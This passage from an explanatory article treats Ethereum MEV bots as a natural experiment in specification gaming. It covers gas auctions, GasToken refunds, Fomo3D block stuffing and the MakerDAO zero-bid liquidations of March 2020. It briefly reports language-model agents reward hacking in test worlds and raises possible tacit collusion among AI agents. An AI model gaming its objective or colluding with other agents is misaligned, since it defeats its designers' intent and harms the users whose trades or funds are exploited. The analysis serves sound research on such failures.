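# Automated MEV searchers as a natural experiment in agents exploiting open environments

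## How bots make money from the order of blockchain transactions

Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available to whoever controls, or can pay to influence, which transactions enter a blockchain and in what order. A blockchain is a ledger of accounts that many computers maintain jointly, with no company in charge, by adding one batch of transactions (a block) at a time. Since about 2017, people have run bots that search for MEV on public blockchains, especially Ethereum, where anyone can install a program. The bots make money inside programs that other people wrote for other purposes, sometimes in ways those people welcomed but often in ways they did not. AI safety researchers study a closely related problem, in which an AI system searches for whatever scores well under its rules and finds something the rules permit but their writers never intended.

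### One trade, from the wallet to the block

Suppose a trader wants to buy 10 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, with DAI, a token whose value stays close to one US dollar. The trader enters the order in a wallet, an application that holds the secret key to an account, and the wallet turns the order into a transaction. According to *Transactions*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, a transaction includes the sender's address, the recipient's address, an amount, optional input data, limits on the fee, and a signature proving that the account's owner authorized it. The recipient here is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds funds and runs exactly as written when anyone calls it. The input data specify which function to run and with what values, for example to buy 10 ETH for no more than 23,000 DAI.

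Another page of the documentation, *Introduction to smart contracts*, compares such a program to a vending machine, which releases a snack to anyone who puts in the right money and presses the right button. Anyone can write and install a contract, and any person or other contract can call it. Nobody can undo a call once it has run. The code doesn't check the caller's purpose and runs whenever the inputs satisfy its conditions.

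The wallet sends the signed transaction to a node, one of the computers that maintain the network. According to Cyfrin Updraft's programming lesson *the lifecycle of a transaction*, the node then checks the transaction, puts it in its mempool (the waiting area for transactions not yet in a block) and sends copies to its neighbours, which do the same. The order is now public, so anyone who runs a node can see that someone is about to buy 10 ETH, which exchange they are using and the most they will pay.

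Every 12 seconds, the Ethereum protocol selects one validator, a party that has put down a deposit for the right to propose blocks. That validator's block determines which waiting transactions run and in what order. As other validators vote for the block, it becomes harder to reverse, until doing so would take an attack costing billions of dollars. The protocol doesn't require transactions to run in the order they arrive. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), an analysis by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, attributes MEV to the lack of such a rule. A decentralized network has no practical way to give transactions timestamps that are both precise and hard to falsify, so it has no single queue, and whoever assembles the block can choose the order.

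Fees help determine the order of transactions on Ethereum. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and for each unit, as *Gas and fees* explains, the sender pays a base fee and a tip. The protocol sets the base fee and destroys the proceeds. The base fee changes by at most 12.5 percent per block, depending on how full the previous block was. The tip goes to the validator, and a higher tip can get a transaction an earlier place in the same block. A plain transfer of ETH uses 21,000 units of gas. At a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), it costs 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. A trade through a contract costs more because it takes more computation. Once a transaction is in a block, the sender owes the fee even if the transaction fails.

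### A price that depends on who goes first

The contract that receives the trader's order belongs to a decentralized exchange (DEX), a trading venue run by smart contracts. Uniswap, a widely used DEX, fills orders from pools of tokens instead of matching buyers' and sellers' offers as a stock exchange does. Each pool holds reserves of two tokens, which the public deposits for a share of the fees, and computes its price from those reserves alone. If x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, every trade must leave the product x · y at least as large as it was before.

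Suppose the pool holds 100 ETH and 200,000 DAI, so the product is 20 million and the price is 2,000 DAI per ETH. After the trader takes out 10 ETH, 90 remain, and the pool must then hold 20,000,000 / 90, or about 222,222 DAI. The trader therefore pays 22,222 DAI (leaving out the pool's fee), which is about 11 percent above the starting price but within the limit of 23,000. If someone else's purchase of 10 ETH runs first, the trader's order would take the pool from 90 ETH to 80, which requires 250,000 DAI in reserve. The same 10 ETH would then cost 27,778 DAI, or 5,556 more, solely because the trader's order ran second.

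Because 27,778 exceeds the limit, the trade fails. The contract raises an error, Ethereum undoes everything the transaction had done, and the trader keeps the DAI and loses only the gas fee. This all-or-nothing execution, called atomicity, protects the trader here and helps bots even more. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), a study of trading bots on Ethereum, describes how an operator can install a contract that makes several trades in one transaction and cancels all of them if any one fails. In its example, a token is on sale for 2 ETH while another order offers to buy it for 3 ETH. A trader on a conventional exchange might buy the token, miss the sale, and be left holding it, but on Ethereum the contract completes both trades or neither, and a failed attempt costs only gas.

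### Extractable value and extracted value

The documentation page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* defines MEV as the most that anyone can take from producing a block, beyond the standard reward and gas fees, by including, excluding or reordering transactions. The M stood for "miner" when miners still chose the contents of blocks. Four kinds recur throughout the record. Arbitrage means buying a token on one exchange and selling it at a higher price on another. Liquidation means repaying a borrower's loan when the collateral no longer safely covers it, and receiving collateral worth more than the repayment. Front-running means placing a transaction just ahead of someone else's to profit from it. A sandwich attack places one transaction just before a trade and another just after it, so that the trader gets a worse price and the bot keeps the difference. Placing the second transaction is called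 back-running.

Designers of exchanges and lending contracts rely on some of this activity. In the example above, the trader's purchase pushes the pool's price to about 2,469 DAI per ETH while ETH still sells for 2,000 elsewhere, and the price stays there until somebody sells ETH into the pool for a profit. As Daian and colleagues note, exchanges of this type need constant arbitrage to keep their rates in line with the market. Lending contracts offer a fee to anyone who liquidates a bad loan, so that lenders get their money back. Sandwich attacks provide no such service. ESMA compares front-running on blockchains with front-running in conventional finance, which is unlawful because it exploits non-public information and breaches an intermediary's duty to its clients. The comparison is loose at best, because the mempool is public and a bot's operator usually has no clients.

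Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on MEV, write the definition for a single blockchain as follows:

MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), over all σ in Σ(A)

Here s₀ is the state of all accounts before the block, A is the set of transactions that could go into the block, and Σ(A) contains every way of choosing and ordering some of them. A has to include transactions the extractor writes, or the formula would not cover sandwich attacks.

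The formula gives potential value, the most that could be extracted with perfect information and execution. Twenty transactions can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so nobody can find this maximum by trying them all, though for some contracts a mathematical proof can establish it. Realized value is what bots and block producers actually earn, after subtracting costs and the opportunities lost to faster rivals, failed attempts and late messages.

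Nearly all published dollar figures are estimates of realized value. Daian and colleagues found that one narrow type of arbitrage had yielded at least $6 million by early 2019. Mancino and Sevim collect later measurements, including about $675 million from arbitrage and sandwich attacks on Ethereum before September 2022, and $233.8 million over 19 months to March 2025 from arbitrage between DEXs and conventional crypto exchanges. These figures cover different strategies and use different methods, so they cannot be added together or read as a trend. ESMA says MEV is hard to measure because some of the data are private, accounts carry no names, and the two halves of a sandwich may come from different wallets. It also notes that a high fee may come from someone trying to front-run or from a user in a hurry.

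### Searchers, builders, relays and validators

A validator could in principle collect all the MEV in its own block, but finding it takes skill and equipment, so specialists called searchers do this work. A searcher is a person or firm that runs a bot to look for MEV, and the word can also refer to the bot.

On Ethereum since 2022, a searcher who finds a profitable trade typically sends it to a builder as a bundle, a short list of transactions in a fixed order, with a sealed bid attached. The builder combines bundles and ordinary transactions into a whole block, ordered to maximize total revenue, and offers the validator a payment for proposing it. A relay checks the block and sends the validator a summary of it with the builder's offer. The relay withholds the contents until the validator has signed, because a validator who could read the block beforehand could copy the searchers' trades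 and keep the profit. The validator signs the summary with the highest offer, and the block goes out to the network.

MEV-Boost, software from the research and development organization Flashbots, connects these parties. Its use is optional, but ESMA cites a 2023 estimate that 85 to 95 percent of Ethereum's blocks came through it. A few builders assemble most blocks. Users can also keep their orders out of the public mempool by sending them directly to builders.

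Sending a sandwich as a bundle removes the risk that one half lands without the other. A bot that sends the two halves through the public mempool does run that risk, which is why *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* classes the sandwich as riskier than arbitrage. ESMA treats the sandwich as free of that risk because it is describing bundled transactions.

Searchers give up most of the money. When many bots compete for the same trade, such as an arbitrage between two DEXs, the winner may pay 90 percent or more of its revenue to get its transaction into a block.

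### Two specifications with different authors

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind. *Specification gaming* (2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Only the Lego example involved a faulty reward, since the walking robot succeeded because the researchers were wrong about what the simulator allowed. Krakovna and colleagues count both as gaming because they treat the environment,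 as well as the reward, as part of a task's specification.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from researchers across machine learning. It discusses systems that satisfy only the literal terms of a training signal separately from systems that break constraints their developers thought the environment imposed.

The separation matters more for MEV bots because different people write the two specifications. Protocol designers and contract developers write the environment rules, which are what the protocol and its contracts actually permit. The bot's operator sets its objective, usually profit. A sandwich bot that earns money does what its owner wants, so it is more like the sliding robot than the flipped block. The failure is that the exchange's code accepts any valid trade in whatever order the block lists it, while the exchange's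 designers hoped traders would get a fair price.

Krakovna and colleagues remark that the same exploit can show ingenuity to someone testing a learning algorithm and be a fault to someone who wants Lego stacked. In their setting, one research team may well hold both views. With MEV, the people who hold these views have opposed interests, and a bot owner who finds a loophole has good reason to keep it secret.

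Owners can also misspecify what they want. An owner wants money that stays in the account, but the bot applies a narrower test, such as whether a trial run of a transaction on its own computer ends with a higher balance. Transactions that pass this test usually make the owner money, but some can lose the owner's funds.

The designers' intent is harder to establish than the code or the profit. Mancino and Sevim recount that in August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, a pseudonymous trader called pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners could insert their own transactions around a victim's, and that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, replied and acknowledged the concern. The designers went ahead with a system that allowed it. Later sandwich attacks were therefore probably not all a surprise to them, though few people would say they wanted the attacks.

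*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which a language model learns during training, from specification gaming in deployment, where a model exploits a flaw in its assigned task. A bot operating on live contracts is closer to the second, whoever or whatever devised its strategy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small text-based test worlds with two scores, an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden one that tracks what the designers wanted. Leading models earned high observed rewards while failing on the hidden score, with no training on the tasks. On a blockchain, profit corresponds to the observed reward, but the ledger contains no hidden score. Anyone who claims that a bot defeated the designers' purpose has to support the claim with documents, public statements and later repairs to the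 code.

### Grounds for calling it a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, events outside a researcher's control change the conditions for some people or from some moment on, and the researcher compares outcomes with and without the change, much as in a planned experiment. The standard example is John Snow's comparison of cholera deaths in 1850s London between houses supplied by different water companies. Several features of the history of MEV lend themselves to the same kind of comparison.

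Uniswap's core contracts cannot refuse a user, and no one can pause them or reverse a trade. So the strategies used there come from thousands of strangers with money at stake, who try a wider range of ideas than any research team would come up with.

The reward is also measurable, because profit appears as a change in account balances. Daian and colleagues observe that a bot's aim is often clear from the transaction itself, since the bot can combine a purchase and a sale in one transaction. Arbitrage with a conventional exchange is an exception, because half of the trade takes place off the ledger.

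Anyone can read the ledger back to the first block. It includes failed attempts that reached a block, because their senders still paid fees, whereas laboratory studies of gaming often report only the exploits that worked. But the ledger does not preserve the mempool, so researchers who want bids that were replaced by higher ones have to record them in real time.

Finally, the rules change at known times. Ethereum introduced the base fee in August 2021 and replaced miners with validators in September 2022. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) give the time of a later upgrade, Fusaka, to the second: 21:49:11 UTC on December 3, 2025. The next upgrade would directly affect MEV. According to the documentation's page on it, *Glamsterdam*, the exchange of a block for a payment between builder and validator would become part of the protocol, making relays optional. The upgrade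 reached a first long-lived test network on October 6, 2026. On October 22 the Ethereum Foundation postponed the second test without setting a new date, which gives researchers more time to record how the market behaves under the current rules.

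## Bidding for a place in the block, 2017 to 2019

Before Ethereum had builders and relays, bots competed publicly for position in a block by outbidding one another on fees. Daian and colleagues named these contests, which nobody designed, priority gas auctions. Every Ethereum account numbers its transactions, and the chain accepts only one transaction from an account with a given number, so a sender can replace a stuck transaction with one that has the same number and a higher price per unit of gas. Miners, who chose the contents of blocks until 2022, generally put the best-paying transactions first. Bots pursuing an arbitrage that only the first transaction could capture could therefore keep raising their bids until the next block appeared.

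### Nine months of recorded bids

Daian and colleagues modified standard node software to log pending transactions, so that they could capture bids that never reached the ledger. They ran six of these nodes in several data centres over nine months. They first watched accounts that had already carried out riskless arbitrage, then added any other account that replaced a transaction at about ten times the going gas price. The nodes logged 708,385,840 observations but far fewer distinct bids, because they typically received the same transaction hundreds of times from different neighbours.

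"Flash Boys 2.0" counted only "pure revenue", in which a single transaction makes several trades and leaves the bot with more of every asset it traded. This produced the lower bound of $6 million. The true total was higher because the count left out riskier strategies and smaller exchanges. The profit figures may be too high because they omit the cost of servers and failed attempts.

Most of these opportunities attracted only one visible bidder. Across 138,948 transactions, the median bot kept 65 percent of the revenue after fees.

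### The auction of November 15, 2018

On November 15, 2018, someone on a small exchange called TokenStore offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a programming error. A bot could buy the token from an ordinary seller for about 0.14 ETH and sell it to that buyer for 0.93 ETH in one transaction.

Two bots competed for the trade. The first opened at 25.10 gwei per unit of gas. The second arrived 1.6 seconds later with a bid of 25.00 and almost immediately raised it to 28.75. The first bot replied with 28.81 about a twentieth of a second later. In under 14 seconds they sent 85 bids between them, the last for 8,856 gwei. The miner had apparently settled the contents of its block about five seconds into the auction, so the later bids had no effect, but neither bot could have known this.

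| | Winning bot | Losing bot |
|---|---|---|
| Bids sent | 42 | 43 |
| Gas price of the bid in the block | 134.02 gwei | 133.76 gwei |
| Gas used | 113,265 | 33,547 |
| Fee paid | 0.0152 ETH ($5.13) | 0.0045 ETH ($1.52) |
| Revenue | 0.789 ETH ($267) | none |
| Result | gain of 0.774 ETH ($262) | loss of 0.0045 ETH ($1.52) |

Daian and colleagues give $267 as both the revenue and the profit. At their exchange rate of $338.15 per ETH, the profit was about $262, excluding some Free Coin that the bot also kept. The loser's transaction was also included in the block but failed because the trade was no longer available, so the loser still owed a fee.

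That fee can make offering more than the prize is worth a better choice than dropping out. "Flash Boys 2.0" compares the contest to the dollar auction, a puzzle that the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, in which people bid for a dollar and the losers also have to pay. The last bids in the November auction had reached this stage. If a win and a loss used the amounts of gas in the table, winning at 8,856 gwei would have cost about 1.00 ETH for a prize of 0.79 ETH, a loss of 0.21 ETH. Losing at the same bot's previous bid of 7,701 gwei would have cost about 0.26 ETH. The bot may not have calculated this, since a program that always raised its bid by 15 percent would have sent the same bid.

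The money came from somebody's mistake, as it commonly did. The most profitable bot in the study often exploited typing errors. Some of the people who lost money found its account on a public website and left comments. One described himself as a single parent in a job he hated and asked for mercy. Another wrote that the money belonged to his whole village. The researchers could not verify these stories.

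### Faster bots and smaller raises

Over the months of recording, the bots got faster. Early auctions mostly had ten raises or fewer per bot, while later ones had more raises and shorter delays. The measured delays are rough because the researchers had to discard implausible values from their equipment, but the growing number of raises doesn't depend on precise timing. Speed helped because a bot that heard of a rival's bid sooner could answer it before the block closed.

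A slow bot could sometimes do better by ignoring its rival and raising its bid on a fixed schedule, a strategy Daian and colleagues call blind raising. If the rival takes longer to see each bid than the blind bot takes to send the next one, the rival is always responding to an outdated bid.

Bots had at first raised their bids by various fixed steps, such as 12.5, 21 or 70 percent. Over time, nearly all of them settled on typical raises of 12.5 or 15 percent, at or near the smallest raise that would still reach the miners. Parity, then the most common node software, was set to pass along a replacement only if it raised the sender's previous bid by at least 12.5 percent.

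Small raises are good for bidders as a group. In a sealed-bid auction, where each side makes one secret offer, two equally capable bots should each offer almost the whole prize, which leaves the miner with nearly everything. In the open auctions studied in "Flash Boys 2.0", winners kept most of the revenue on average. The paper predicted that sealed bids would become normal once Ethereum stopped using miners, and the auction system that replaced the fee wars did use them.

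### Cooperation held up by a threat

Competing bots raise their bids gently, and Daian and colleagues offer a model in which doing so is a form of cooperation. Two bots take turns at set times, and each raises its bid by the minimum. If one bids early or raises by more than the minimum, the other immediately bids the full value of the prize plus the cost of losing, so nobody can make a profit. The threat is believable because carrying it out is no worse for the punisher than losing the auction.

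A cheat gains only if a miner closes the block before the other bot can respond. Blocks then arrived at random, about every 15 seconds on average, and the authors estimated the response delay at 0.1 seconds. The chance that a block closes within that delay is

1 − e^(−0.1/15) ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 percent. In the other 99.3 percent of cases, the cheat ends up paying for a failed bid. A bot that waits its turn holds the highest bid about half of the time for as long as the auction remains profitable, and this is worth much more. The authors checked every turn up to the point where fees would consume the prize, and found that cooperating always had the higher expected payoff. The arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither bot can do better by changing its strategy alone.

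The arrangement depends on quick detection. If turns last two seconds and the delay is three seconds, cheating becomes profitable at some point in the auction. A bot that expects its rival to cheat on a later turn gains by cheating first. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the arrangement fails from the start. By shortening the delay, the race for speed would also have made the threat more effective.

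"Flash Boys 2.0" argues that the bots moved towards behaviour that its model approximates, and that this could happen without any communication between their owners. It does not claim that the bots cooperated perfectly or reached the model's exact equilibrium. A perfect cartel would divide the prizes in private and have no need to bid. Some of the single-bidder auctions could have resulted from such a deal, but this can't be determined from the ledger. The paper also looked for signs of collusion between bots and miners and found none, since the bots' transactions were spread evenly across mining pools.

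The 12.5 percent raises are not enough to support even the limited claim. The same study describes a purely competitive strategy, reactive counterbidding, in which a bot outbids its rival as soon as it can and by as little as the rules allow. Two closely matched bots playing this way would also raise by 12.5 percent. The two strategies differ in timing, because a cooperating bot waits. Cooperating bots would also keep the number of bids down, but the recorded number went up. Smaller raises would account for part of that increase. Tacit cooperation, which is also a possibility among AI agents, is hard to tell apart from cautious competition when the bids are the only evidence.

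### GasToken and the price of tidiness

Every Ethereum node has to store the data that contracts save, so from the start the protocol refunded some gas to anyone who deleted data. In March 2018, Lorenz Breidenbach, Philip Daian and Florian Tramèr released GasToken, a contract that let people stockpile these refunds. Users stored worthless data when gas was cheap and deleted it when gas was expensive, and the refund reduced the fee for whatever else they were doing at the time.

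This had a second advantage for bots in an auction. Miners ranked bids by the price per unit of gas and assumed that the amount of gas would stay about the same. A refund lowered the amount, so a bot could offer a higher price per unit for the same total cost. For example, if a refund had halved the gas charged for a winning trade, the bot that lost in November could have offered twice as much per unit without planning to spend more. The gas bots used per trade fell sharply after the release, and by early 2019 Daian and colleagues considered the token necessary to compete.

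GasToken is a clear case of specification gaming, though people devised it and the bots only adopted it. The protocol's designers wanted less clutter and rewarded its removal, which made it profitable to add clutter first. *EIP-3529* (Buterin and Swende, 2021), a formal proposal to change the protocol, said that refunds were meant to encourage "good state hygiene" but that the benefits had turned out far smaller than expected. It proposed abolishing the refund for deleting contracts and cutting the one for clearing storage until the existing "exploits" were no longer profitable.

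The change took effect on August 5, 2021, nearly three and a half years after GasToken came out. 1inch, a company that had issued an improved version called CHI, told its users in *Ethereum's London hard fork will make some tokens useless* that CHI and GST2, a version of the original, would become obsolete. A smaller refund for clearing storage remained. Buterin, Swende and Brouwer (2021) proposed removing that too in *EIP-3298*, which is still a draft.

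GasToken was the second time members of the group had changed the market they were studying. The first was in August 2017, when some of them published a blog post about the dangers of arbitrage on DEXs. They had measured about $4,500 a day in available profit on EtherDelta, then the main exchange for such trades, and had run a bot that captured 58 percent of the opportunities it tried for. Other bots soon outcompeted theirs. Most of the bots that were profitable in early 2019 had started shortly after the post, and Daian and colleagues write that it "inadvertently sparked a thriving cottage bot economy". The timing fits that claim, but the exchanges were also growing, so some of these bots would probably have appeared anyway. The record can't show how soon bot owners would have found these strategies without help.

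### Winning Fomo3D by filling blocks

Miners' preference for high fees also allowed a cruder strategy, in which a bidder bought nearly all the space in several consecutive blocks. The best-known case is Fomo3D, a gambling game on Ethereum in 2018. Players bought keys from a smart contract, and most of the money went into a pot. A timer counted down from 24 hours, and each purchase added 30 seconds. When the timer reached zero, whoever had bought the last key won the largest share of the pot. Keys became more expensive as the game went on, so that the round would eventually end. Players wrote bots to buy a key whenever the timer ran low.

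On August 22, 2018, one player bought a key and then flooded the network with transactions that did nothing useful but paid very high fees. *The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack* (2018), a reconstruction from the public ledger, found that these transactions took up so much space that no rival managed to buy a key for 175 seconds. The timer ran out and the player collected 10,469 ETH, which Vice valued at just under $3 million. Filling a block cost about 4 ETH. There were twelve blocks between the winning purchase and the end of the round, so filling all of them would have cost about 48 ETH, less than half a percent of the prize.

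One rival seems to have understood what was going on. It offered about eleven times the attacker's gas price and got into one of the last blocks, but its transaction failed because it had set its gas limit too low. It tried again two blocks later, after the timer had run out. The contract paid out the pot on the first call after the timer ended, so the rival spent 1.7 ETH triggering the payment to its opponent.

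Eskandari, Moosavi and Clark (2019), in *SoK: Transparent Dishonesty*, a survey of front-running, put the episode in a separate category, suppression. An ordinary front-runner needs its transaction to do something, whereas three minutes of empty blocks would have served the winner of Fomo3D just as well. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (2021) notes that this kind of attack is expensive and that attackers often use it against lotteries in which the last buyer wins. The prize in such a lottery can be large enough to cover the cost.

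The contract could check only whether anyone had bought a key before time ran out. The rules make sense as a game if purchases stop because nobody is willing to pay for another key, but the attacker stopped people who were still willing from buying one. This may not have gone against the designers' wishes. Vice reported that the game's developer praised the winner's skill, and a game that invites strangers to outlast one another for a pot of money has no obvious definition of foul play. Players won two more rounds with similar attacks, for 3,264 and then 376 ETH. Participation fell along with the prizes, perhaps because players now expected this kind of attack to decide each round.

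### Paying miners to rewrite history

Bots that bid for position were paying miners to order transactions, which miners do anyway. Daian and colleagues worried that MEV could also give miners a financial reason to undo existing blocks. A blockchain keeps a single history because miners earn a reward for adding to the latest block and little or nothing for work on a branch that the others abandon. In early January 2019, one bot made about 100 ETH from an error in an exchange's pricing formula. The block reward was 3 ETH and ordinary fees were 0.022 ETH. A miner who managed to replace that block could have made the same trade and kept the proceeds, earning far more than by adding a new block on top.

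"Flash Boys 2.0" calls the more ambitious version, which rewrites blocks further back in the chain, a time-bandit attack. In the paper's example, a token's price rises from $1 to $3 within a day, after buyers have spent $1 million on it at the lower price. An attacker with most of the network's computing power could rebuild that day's blocks to make all of those purchases itself, gaining $2 million. Renting the computing power for 24 hours would have cost an estimated $1.78 million at March 2019 prices, leaving a profit of $220,000.

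The example favors the attacker because it assumes that that much computing power can be rented at the listed price, and that people will still pay $3 for the token after a day of the ledger has been replaced. It also doesn't account for rival attackers, which the paper leaves to future research.

In mid-2021, people in the Ethereum community began to discuss software that would let miners accept bribes to replace recent blocks. Flashbots, which already ran a market between searchers and miners, refused to support it. It argued that miners as a group would lose because the attacks would undermine confidence in Ethereum and hasten the planned switch to validators, which would end mining. Flashbots also said that nobody knew whether such attacks were already happening.

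Konstantopoulos and Buterin (2021) argued that Ethereum's switch to proof of stake would make it much harder to replace recent blocks. Under proof of work, a miner with a modest share of the computing power could find two or three blocks in a row by luck. Under proof of stake, a randomly chosen committee of validators votes on each block, and at the time a committee had 6,125 members. An attacker with 45 percent of all validators would have had roughly one chance in a quadrillion of controlling a majority of a given committee, and an attacker with 49 percent would have had about a 6 percent chance. Blocks also become final after about 13 minutes. Konstantopoulos and Buterin acknowledged subtler attacks that need fewer validators, but said fixes for them were known.

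In 2025, ESMA still listed rewriting blockchain history among the risks of MEV, although it considered the attack less likely now that validators leave the search for MEV to others. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) points to an attack that would not require replacing a block. Validators' computers are less anonymous than intended, so an attacker who is due to propose the next block might stop the current proposer from publishing one, and then take the MEV from both turns.

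There appears to be no documented case of an Ethereum miner or validator rewriting past blocks to take the MEV in them. Miners did, however, replace one another's blocks for profit. *Uncle Maker*, by Yaish, Stern and Zohar, found that F2Pool, then the second-largest mining pool, had manipulated its blocks' timestamps for two years without anyone noticing. This gave its blocks an advantage over competing ones and increased its share of mining rewards. The paper doesn't show that F2Pool chose which blocks to replace based on the trades inside them.

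Validators' blocks also sometimes drop out of the chain, usually because they were late. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) examined 9,297 such blocks from January 2024 to June 2026. A discarded block reveals trades that users had sent privately, and bots sandwiched 2,875 of those trades when the trades went into a later block. Anyone able to deliberately get a block discarded could expose trades this way, and Heimbach and colleagues could not determine from their data whether anyone already had.

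## Collateral sold for nothing in the MakerDAO auctions of March 2020

Unlike the money bots fought over in the fee wars, the profit MakerDAO offered them was intentional. MakerDAO, a lending protocol on Ethereum, relied on bots to buy the collateral of failed loans. On March 12 and 13, 2020, most of those bots could not bid, and a few others took about $8.3 million of ether for nothing or almost nothing.

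### How the auctions worked

MakerDAO issues DAI, the dollar-linked token. A borrower locks ether in a contract called a vault and receives newly created DAI. In 2020 the ether had to be worth at least 150 percent of the debt. If its value fell below that level, anyone could trigger a liquidation, in which the protocol seized the collateral, added a 13 percent penalty to the debt and auctioned the ether in lots of up to 50 ETH. Independent bots called keepers bid on the lots. Holders of a second token, MKR, voted on settings such as auction length.

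Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, describe two phases of bidding. Keepers first offered rising amounts of DAI for all the ether in the lot. Once a bid covered the debt, they competed by offering to accept less ether for that amount, and the borrower got the rest back. Bidding closed when a set time had passed since the last bid, or when the auction reached its maximum length.

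Suppose a borrower owes 5,000 DAI against 50 ETH, and the price of ether falls just below $150. With the penalty, the auction has to raise 5,650 DAI. If keepers bid the price up to 97 percent of market value, the winner pays 5,650 DAI for about 39 ETH and the borrower recovers about 11. If the only bid is zero, the winner takes all 50 ETH. The borrower keeps the borrowed DAI but gets no ether back, and 5,000 DAI remain in circulation with no collateral behind them.

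### Liquidation on an ordinary day

The auctions usually worked as designed. In *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System*, Kjäer (2021) studied a year of ether auctions starting in November 2019. The median auction outside March 12 and 13 achieved 97.4 percent of the market price, as measured by MakerDAO's price feed. That was good for borrowers, but it left keepers little to cover fees, trading costs and the cost of holding DAI in reserve. Kjäer suspected that these thin margins discouraged new keepers from joining.

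Few keepers took part even in normal conditions. Across 6,762 MakerDAO liquidations up to April 2021, Qin and colleagues counted an average of 1.99 bidders and 2.63 bids per auction. These averages include the March auctions, so participation on ordinary days may have been slightly higher. Bidding was also risky, and in 641 cases the winner lost money because the price of the collateral moved during the auction.

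Aave, Compound and dYdX, the other large lenders in the study, sold collateral at a fixed discount instead. In one example, a liquidator repays $4,200 of debt and immediately receives ether worth $4,620. In about 74 percent of these liquidations, the liquidator paid an above-average transaction fee, which Qin and colleagues read as a sign of competition. A fixed discount rules out a sale at zero even if only one liquidator turns up, but it often sells more collateral than is necessary to make the loan safe again.

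### March 12, 2020, in order

As investors panicked over COVID-19, ether fell 43 percent in a day, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. People rushed to sell or rescue their loans, and the average gas price rose more than sixfold to almost 80 gwei. Hourly averages approached 200 gwei that day and passed 400 the next.

MakerDAO's contracts used hour-old prices to give borrowers time to react. Congestion delayed the updates further, and at one point the feed showed $166 while ether traded at about $130. Some borrowers used the extra time to save their vaults. When the update arrived, the reported price dropped by more than 20 percent at once, and many vaults became open to liquidation at the same time. Automated services that some borrowers relied on to protect their vaults often failed because the price jumped past the level at which they were supposed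 to act.

MakerDAO's own post-mortem, *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), counts about four active keepers, running several bots between them. One belonged to the Maker Foundation, the organization behind the protocol's development, and technical problems made it hard for that keeper to bid for several hours. Another ran out of DAI. A bid tied up a keeper's DAI until someone outbid it or the auction closed, and a winner then had to exchange the ether for more DAI, which was so scarce that it traded as high as $1.13. The other two submitted bids of zero DAI.

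Software faults made the shortage worse. Kjäer writes that many keeper bots never checked whether their transactions had gone through, and a transaction stuck at a low fee held up every later one from the same account. The Foundation's bot had no adequate way to adjust its fees until its developers added one the next day. Keepers who could still bid also had reason to hesitate. An opinion piece in CoinDesk that month mentioned users who had bought ether for 170 DAI and sold it two hours later for 130.

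An auction closed after ten minutes without a new bid, so an opening bid of zero won if no rival's bid reached a block in that time. In the worst hour, from 3 to 4 p.m. on March 12, almost 800 ether auctions ended, and Kjäer found that at least three quarters of them raised next to nothing. Bidding worked fairly well from 5 to 11 p.m. and then broke down again after midnight. Glassnode reports that copycats joined in after noticing the first zero bids. According to MakerDAO, other keepers eventually found more DAI and outbid the later zero bids.

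Kjäer's figures for ether auctions show how brief the failure was:

| Period | Auctions | Share that covered the debt |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2019 to March 11, 2020 | 626 | 96.8% |
| March 12 and 13 | 4,094 | 29.6% |
| March 14 to 16 | 102 | 61.8% |
| March 17 to November 17, 2020 | 356 | 100% |

### Adding up the losses

The usual count of zero bids comes from whiterabbit, a research team cited by CoinDesk. The team found that 1,462 of 3,994 auctions, or 36.6 percent, ended at zero, with losses of $8.325 million. MakerDAO put the total at 4,447 auctions. Kjäer's count of 4,094 covers only ether vaults on two days, and its method starts from recorded bids, so it would miss any auction in which nobody bid. That probably explains some of the gap with MakerDAO's total.

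In Kjäer's data, 2,884 auctions did not raise enough to cover the debt, about twice the number of zero bids whiterabbit counted. About half of these auctions therefore apparently sold the collateral for more than zero but less than the debt.

The dollar figures differ more, mostly because they measure different losses. MakerDAO reported that the auctions fell about 5.4 million DAI short of the debts, a loss to the protocol. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) put that shortfall at $6 million and added that borrowers received up to $2.5 million less of their excess collateral than working auctions might have returned. These two losses total about $8.5 million, close to whiterabbit's figure for the ether taken.

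Estimates of $4 million to $4.5 million seem to describe the deficit remaining in the protocol's accounts. Glassnode explains that the protocol's rules first use DAI from a reserve called the Maker Buffer to cover such debts, which would make the remaining deficit smaller than the original shortfall. Penalties collected in the successful auctions probably covered some of the shortfall too.

MakerDAO's rules made MKR holders pay for the deficit. The protocol created new MKR, which diluted the existing tokens, and sold it for DAI. By March 29 it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million DAI. According to The Block, each auction offered up to 250 MKR for 50,000 DAI, and bidders competed by accepting less MKR. The totals imply that winners accepted about 198 MKR on average. So the protocol could attract competing bids a week after the crash, when bidders had several days' notice and the network was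 calmer.

### The bidder who was supposed to be there

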